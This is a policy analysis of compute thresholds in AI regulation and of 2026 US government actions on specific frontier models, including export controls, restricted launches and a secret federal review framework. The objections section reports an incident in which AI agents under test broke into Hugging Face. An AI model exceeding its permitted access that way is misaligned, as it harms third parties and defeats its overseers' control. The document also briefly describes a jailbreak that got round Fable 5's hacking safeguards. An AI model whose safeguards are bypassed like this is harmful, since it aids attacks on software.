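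Reasoning models create a separate problem because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and often do better when they write more of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The state laws count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, in which the developer rewards successful attempts, but they leave out the computation used to answer questions afterwards, which isn't training. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much their users are willing to pay.

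Distillation is a third way to stay under the threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers or worked solutions, then trains a smaller model on them, which gains some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the training compute. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate that data if the data is private, but not the compute used to train the large model. The state laws include the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, but do not mention a new model trained on another model's answers. If the two models belong to different companies, the developer of the small one may not know how much compute the large one took.

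Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while smaller models below it gain abilities that only frontier models once had.

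### The argument over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it the following year with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

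That comparison somewhat overstates the case against counting compute, because the smaller model was trained on far more text. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, which by the usual formula comes to 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute as Llama, though it had 22 times as many parameters. Still, a fivefold gain in well under a year is enough to cause problems for any fixed threshold.

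Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, accepted much of this, so they wanted compute used only as a first filter before capability tests. On this view, a false alarm does little harm because it only leads to closer examination. Missing a dangerous small model is tolerable if new dangers appear first in the largest models, because officials will have had time to study a capability before it appears in smaller ones.

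The disagreement is over which danger the law should address. If officials mainly want warning of new capabilities, a compute threshold works reasonably well, and the two years of slippage give them useful time to prepare. But the threshold doesn't keep a known capability from spreading widely, because it fails just when the capability becomes cheap. Hooker's proposals, which included thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk, would help with outdated numbers but do less about a small model with one dangerous skill.

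Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift in spending from training models to running them would weaken rules based on training compute. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. They expected a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a developer could find it harder to predict whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on the size of its rivals' training runs.

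The laws already contain some of the suggested repairs. The EU can designate a model below the threshold and exempt one above it. The American states include 10^26 in the definition of a frontier model, so officials can do neither without a change in the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A compute threshold meets both criteria more easily than a capability threshold. By contrast, the federal government's test of cyber capabilities is classified, so no outsider can apply it.

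Another fix is to consider the company as well as the model. In its 2026 amendments, New York switched from compute to revenue to decide which developers were large enough for the heavier duties, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is easy to check and spares small firms, but it is a strange measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train one of the largest models in the world without having to publish a safety framework.

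## Government requests about particular models, April to September 2026

Between April and September 2026, American officials dealt with developers one model at a time, mostly in private, and not only through public laws that tell every developer in advance what it must do. They worried about models that are good at breaking into computer systems, and they bargained mainly over who could use those models.

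Anthropic announced the first of these models, Mythos, in early April. It can find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

### The chips to run Mythos

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April. The administration wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Both sides described the meeting warmly in public.

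By 1 May, White House officials had told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of compute. The plan would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, and Bloomberg followed with a report citing an unnamed official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

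This compute was for running the model, not training it. Each new customer takes up chip time that an existing one might want. The New York Times's DealBook reported that officials raised the problem with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company. According to TradingPedia's summary of that report, the officials said Anthropic might have to ration Mythos even among its highest-priority users, which could leave the government without a tool it needed to repair its own software. Security rules also keep some of Google's AI chips out of certain classified systems, and officials were looking for ways to clear the chips faster.

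Anthropic denied the shortage. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing further users with the government. Neither account includes figures. Officials who wanted priority had a reason to stress a shortage, and Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing, which gave it a reason to deny one.

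This was the only case in these months about compute, and the government wanted more of it. The same chips can often train or run models, so a promise to reserve capacity for federal agencies could slow a training run, but none of the accounts mentions such a promise.

They also don't mention a legal power behind the White House's objection, but the government had leverage as a customer. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks about military use of its models broke down, and the White House was now considering how to bring the company back. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to whichever agency negotiates the contract.

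### The testing agreements of May

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May, were more orderly. CAISI would test the companies' models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement describes the agreements' aims but does not reproduce their text. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to delay a release or a training run.

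People at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House's wider oversight plans partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Some officials at the time wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, but within six weeks the government had blocked two.

### How an export control took two models off the market

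At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards that were supposed to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries the report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter.

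Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. An order about foreigners can cut off American customers too, because of how export law works and how the letter applied it:

1. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. The department need not publish a general rule first.
2. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees.
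3. The letter treated using a model over the internet as receiving it, although the user never gets a copy.
4. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply at short notice only by cutting off all of them.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

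The law firm Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers novel. The department's export bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that the department assumed in the letter it already had. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, but says this worry had never before been used to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, which probably left the court little to decide.

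The letter did not explain what the danger was. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, and the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it had seen Fable find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process.

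Anthropic had a point, since withdrawing one model does little good if rival models can do the same thing. But Fable was Mythos with safeguards, so a broader jailbreak would have exposed much more than this one did. Anthropic itself said in its statement that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the wider concern in Washington was misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries.

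In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. Other departments review export licence applications, but they had not reviewed the letter. Kessler said a letter imposing a licence requirement does not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

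The published account of Kessler's testimony contains no findings from the evaluation, so outsiders have little to compare with Anthropic's description of the jailbreak.

### The talks that lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown then led the negotiations with Lutnick and others, while Amodei stayed in the background. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

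On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on hacking, came back first, but only for American organisations the government had approved.

A third letter, on 30 June, told Brown that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk. Reuters first reported the news, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*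 quotes Lutnick as saying in September that the company had "gotten religion".

The order mainly affected access and release, but for two weeks it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using either model without a licence. This came closer to restricting internal deployment than any of the other cases, and it may well have slowed some research. However, the reported terms include no limit on training compute or pace. Brown is chief compute officer, but the accounts of his talks with Lutnick are about security measures.

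### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

While Brown was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. Two parts of the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, wanted it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed its account of the request to a person familiar with the matter, and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Information had first reported the request earlier that day, 25 June, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about it.

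The preview began the next day with about 20 companies. OpenAI had shown the government the model over the previous month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's public description was milder than its internal one. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Altman's memo to staff said that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Telling officials who the customers are concedes much less than letting officials choose them. The memo is probably more accurate, since Altman had less reason to soften it for employees who would have to run the preview.

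Officials argued that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, in the words of Axios' source, and wanted to be sure of its safeguards first. OpenAI thought the danger was smaller. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. But OpenAI also said that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model, and cited this as a reason for a phased release, so the two sides may have been closer than their statements suggest.

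OpenAI objected to the procedure in the same post, writing that government control over access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. The full launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. All of this concerned access and release, and training does not come up in any of the accounts.

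### The partner lists

A week after the full launch, CNBC reported that the administration was still choosing who got some models. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that officials now decided which organisations could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Constantin links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

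The White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases, but this did not quite answer the claim. By then anyone could use GPT-5.6, so officials could truthfully say that they were leaving public releases alone even if they were vetting the lists for restricted programmes. There is firmer evidence that they had vetted such a list at least once, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 only to partners whom the government trusted. For the weeks after the controls ended, the claim depends on CNBC's two sources.

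Google took part in a milder way. Forlini notes that on 21 July the company said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. She does not specify whether officials had any say over its customers.

### The request about British testers

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, and there is no public record of whether the companies agreed.

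The British testers were presumably from UK AISI, which Anthropic says worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If the companies complied, the institute would have less time with each model before release, or none. It would have little ground for complaint, because its early access began as a promise Rishi Sunak announced in 2023 and never became a legal right.

The reports cite no legal power for this request either, but the Commerce Department's June interpretation of export law would provide one. Under that interpretation, letting British testers use a model over the internet would count as an export because they are foreign nationals.

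### Requests, orders and *NRA v. Vullo*

The order to Anthropic had a date, a text and penalties. A customer could challenge it in court, and Lutnick had to write again to end it. OpenAI could have refused the request about GPT-5.6 without breaking any known law, and Fortune noted that the company presented its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. A request constrains a company less than an order, but it leaves no formal decision that anyone can appeal.

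A government request can also imply a threat. News of the request to OpenAI came out 13 days after the order to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still off the market. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private parties, but may not use the power of their office to coerce them in order to punish or suppress views the officials dislike. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and had offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated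 violations if that insurer cooperated. The justices had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and on that basis they let the case continue.

To tell coercion from persuasion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences for refusing. OpenAI could have cited the Commerce Department's power, which the department had just used against a rival. Kessler's remark would help a company that later received a similar request.

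Even so, *Vullo* would probably be a weak defence for a developer. It protects speech, and the reported reason for limiting GPT-5.6 was its skill at hacking, not any opinion it might express. How far the First Amendment covers a model's output is also unsettled. A challenger might do better to argue, as Anthropic's customer did, that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. That argument works best against an order, because it is harder to show that officials exceeded their powers when they made a request without claiming any.

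Somebody also has to be willing to sue. In *Vullo*, the insurers settled with their regulator, and the NRA went to court. The nearest equivalent to the NRA here would be a company that officials kept off a partner list, and it might never find out that they had.

The table sets out the six cases. None of their reported terms caps training compute or sets a training pace.

| Case | Who asked for what | Legal power | What the companies conceded | How it became public | What it touched |
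|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April–May | White House opposed adding about 70 companies, partly over compute | None reported | Unclear; Anthropic denied a shortage and kept talking | Unnamed officials; company statement | Access, and compute for running the model |
| Testing agreements, 5 May | CAISI sought models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | None; voluntary agreements | Testing before and after release | Official announcement | Testing and access |
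| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12–30 June | Commerce Department required a licence for access by foreign nationals | Export Control Reform Act; section 744.22 | Shutdown of both models, then stronger safeguards and closer cooperation | Anthropic's statement; leaked letter | Access, release and use by foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | Two White House offices asked for a launch limited to approved partners | None reported | Preview for about 20 companies | Unnamed sources and a staff memo, then OpenAI's post | Access and release |
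| Partner lists, July | Officials reportedly chose members of Glasswing and Daybreak | None reported | Reportedly, the final say over the lists | Two unnamed sources | Access |
| British testers, September | White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | None reported | Unknown | Two unnamed sources | Testing and access |

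## The unpublished federal review framework, May to August 2026

While officials negotiated over particular models, the White House was writing a general procedure for reviewing new ones. The presidential order behind this framework is public, but the framework is secret. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about a briefing on 4 August.

### The May draft and the June order

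Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, Axios reported. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory.

By the time a draft executive order leaked in May, the proposed review was voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full text, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to selected partners. President Trump planned to sign the order in front of technology executives on 21 May, then called the event off. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

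Gizmodo cites two further reasons reported by Politico. Some chief executives could not attend, and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026) wrote that day, in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, that it was not immediately clear how far the order differed from the version Trump had rejected. The two texts are nearly identical. The signed order cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and specified that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would be consulted through the Commerce Secretary. The other changes affect only the wording. The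 rejected draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, so the signed order added no new safeguard to address Sacks's fear about the future of a voluntary scheme.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, in the text the White House published, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework.

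The test measures cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director designates covered models in consultation with other officials. The order specifies no score, list of skills or amount of compute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

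Under the voluntary framework, a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model is covered, even while the model is still under development;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

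The 30 days come before release to the partners, who may get the model before the public does. The order does not limit how long they can have it to themselves. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so a similar launch after a full review would take about six weeks from handover to general release. The order does not require the developer to wait for a favourable result.

Under section 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 to impose mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" on the development or release of models, so they cannot use it to require a licence for a training run. But the clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer whose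 model officials kept for longer than 30 days would need another legal basis to sue.

### From the July talks to the August briefing

In early July, the Financial Times reported talks on release standards. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) said the talks also covered benchmarks and access abroad. Four weeks later, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the framework as nearly final, but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model or whether the process was truly voluntary.

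The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The public does not know what they asked for or what changed as a result. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline.

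The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, lists Meta and Nvidia among the companies there, along with the three that had already seen the draft. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, though the accounts of the meeting mention no signed document. Forlini called the text a draft, so it may not have been as final as the official claimed.

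Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, August). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it does not require the framework to be published. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the White House official had said the day before the meeting.

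Officials reportedly directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

### The reported contents

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework and cites several people briefed on the 4 August meetings. The table compares that account with the published order.

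| | Executive Order 14409 (published text) | Review framework (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the NSA's director designates, using a classified test of cyber capabilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term clearly defined |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded; a clause rules out any restriction on them after release |
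| Timing | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Companies encouraged to submit models as close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from various parts of the administration |
| Security | Protections required, with details left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on access by "employees" |
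| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose them together | Names unknown, as is whether foreign governments qualify |
| Training compute and pace | No limit | No limit reported |

A source separately told Nolan that the two key terms were undefined. Nolan relies on Axios for the limits on employees, so only one outlet's sources support that detail.

The reported definition may be wider than the one in the order. A closed model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would pose a national security risk, yet a test of cyber capabilities would probably not cover it. The two definitions may work together, with the classified test used to decide which state-of-the-art models are risky enough, but none of the reports explains how they relate.

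The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense in a scheme built around trusted partners, because officials cannot choose who gets a model that is free to everyone. But nobody can take back published weights, which is an argument for reviewing open models before release. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He did not think it had ever been the right tool for advanced Chinese open models.

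### Training and internal use

No known part of the framework limits training compute or the pace of training. If companies submit models close to launch, training is already over, and the developer may have been using the model internally for some time. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face questions about their models' architecture and training data, but neither the order nor the leaked accounts mention a duty to disclose the size of a training run.

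The reported limit on employees is the one provision that might affect pace. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review but did not specify whose employees. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment. It could equally mean government employees. The order requires protection against "insider risk" when the government has access to a model. Storing the model securely and logging who uses it would serve that purpose.

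If Nolan is right, a developer could lose up to a month of using the model to help build a successor. If this delayed the next training run by the full 30 days, the developer would fall about 11% below the trend in training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 was growing roughly fourfold a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models and the framework is voluntary.

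### Later disclosures

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His statement is stronger evidence that the process was in use than the anonymous accounts are. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place.

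On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, according to the group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). It sued on 1 September.

Protect Democracy received the first response to its request within two weeks, but almost all of the 132 pages were redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the involvement of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms of a related cybersecurity clearinghouse called Gold Eagle.

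On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had to supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing.

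The office withheld the framework under three exemptions, including the one for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August about unclassified material. The official may have been imprecise, or part of the document may be classified. Another exemption covers privileged communications within and between agencies, but a court might question how far it protects a text that officials had already reviewed with companies. The framework was still secret in early November.

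### Planning around a secret test

A developer sets its compute budget before training, so it knows in advance whether a run will cross a public compute threshold. To predict whether a model will cross a classified capability threshold, it would need to know which skills the test measures, what the cutoff score is, and how well the finished model will perform. That performance is uncertain even when the test is public. Ropes & Gray warned in June that developers might not know in advance whether their models would meet the classified criteria.

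An invented example gives an idea of how much secrecy adds. Suppose that the test is scored from 0 to 100, and a developer can forecast its model's score with a standard error of 10 points. If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, then

probability of being covered = Φ((forecast − threshold) / error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a public threshold of 70, the error is just the 10 points in the forecast. If the threshold is secret and the developer's best guess is 70, with a standard error of 20 points, the combined error is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 points.

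| Forecast score | Chance of being covered, public threshold | Chance of being covered, secret threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 60 | 16% | 33% |
| 90 | 98% | 81% |

Keeping the threshold secret moves every developer's estimate of its chance of being covered closer to 50%. The developer with the weakest model could have ignored a public threshold, but under a secret one it has about a one in eleven chance of being covered. The example understates developers' uncertainty, because it assumes they know which skills the test measures.

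The order partly remedies this by letting a developer ask about a model still under development. But further training can change what the model can do, so an early answer may not hold, and officials reportedly prefer to see models near launch. The simplest precaution is to reserve 30 days in every launch plan. This need not delay the launch by 30 days if the company does its own safety testing at the same time. OpenAI worked in much this way on GPT-5.6.

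A developer can avoid a compute threshold by making its training run slightly smaller, but a secret test is harder to game because the developer does not know what to leave out. A model's cyber capability can also increase after a review, for instance when users give it better tools, and it is unclear from the reports whether the model would then need another review.

Still, a capability test comes closer than a compute threshold to measuring a model's danger. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a more reliable basis for reviewing models than the interim compute thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order. That depends on how good the benchmark is, and outsiders can't check a classified one.

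The government could combine the two approaches. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold based on compute or capability and a secret test for the models that meet it. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, for example, most developers would know that they could ignore the review. A small model that was unusually good at hacking would escape review unless the NSA's director could designate it anyway, much as the European Commission can with models below its own threshold.

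## Objections to the unpublished framework, and the replies

The White House has said little in defence of keeping the review framework private. In August an official told Axios that documents being unclassified did not mean the government was going to "broadcast them to everyone", but gave little reason for withholding them. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, the White House did not respond to a question about its reasons. Most of the arguments for confidentiality therefore come from commentators and from the legal grounds officials gave for refusing Protect Democracy's records request in October.

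The framework reportedly covers testing and early access but does not limit compute or training pace. The dispute is about who may read it, who helped write it, and whether anyone can check how officials apply it.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group in Washington, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. When the rules are private, journalists, rivals, customers and Congress can't tell that a company has broken one, so the company has to worry only about officials, who may have their own reasons to let the matter go.

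On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, noted that the signatories came from both sides of politics. The Center for American Progress and Public Citizen signed alongside the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. The signatories wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.

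The signatories argued that early access to models comes with the power to restrict everyone else's access, and that the public should be able to oversee that power. They also pointed out that Congress was working on AI legislation without being able to read the administration's framework.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) adds that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and that a company left off a partner list cannot find out why. The group contrasts the framework with the response to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed analyses. People working to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure.

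Sources told Axios in September that the framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. Outside readers might have spotted that gap in August if they could have read the text.

Semafor's *View* replies that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government isn't hiding a proper safety test. It says the review mainly gives officials early notice of what is coming, which could help with cyber attack and defence, and a government would keep such matters private anyway. This may well describe the framework accurately, but it's a poor argument for leaving it unpublished. If the review can't establish that a model is safe, customers should know that before they take comfort from the review.

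A better reply is that elected representatives can oversee a secret programme on the public's behalf, as the congressional intelligence committees do with spying. That would answer much of ARI's objection, but only if members of Congress have read the rules, and Protect Democracy alleged in September that they had not.

### Voluntary rules and hidden licences

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". He objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reports. The combination is worse than either feature alone, because it makes it hard both for officials to penalise a company that breaks the rules and for outsiders to shame it, whereas a rule that is only secret or only voluntary leaves one of these checks in place.

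In the framework's favour, officials finished it within 60 days, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for compulsory compute reports was still unfinished when President Biden left office four months later. Companies also seem to be taking part, since OpenAI submitted Astra. But De Mooy thinks the developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. If she is right, the framework faces a different objection, that its rules are less voluntary than they look.

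Adam Thierer of R Street objected to the framework, telling Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Without published criteria, officials can treat two similar models differently and nobody can prove it. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration has a record of making companies compete with each other for favourable treatment.

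The administration can answer that the executive order rules out mandatory licensing under the framework. A licence is permission that a company must have, and there is no public evidence that officials have punished a developer for declining a review. GPT-5.6 went on general sale 13 days after its restricted preview began. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to discretion that rests on relationships instead of published thresholds and deadlines.

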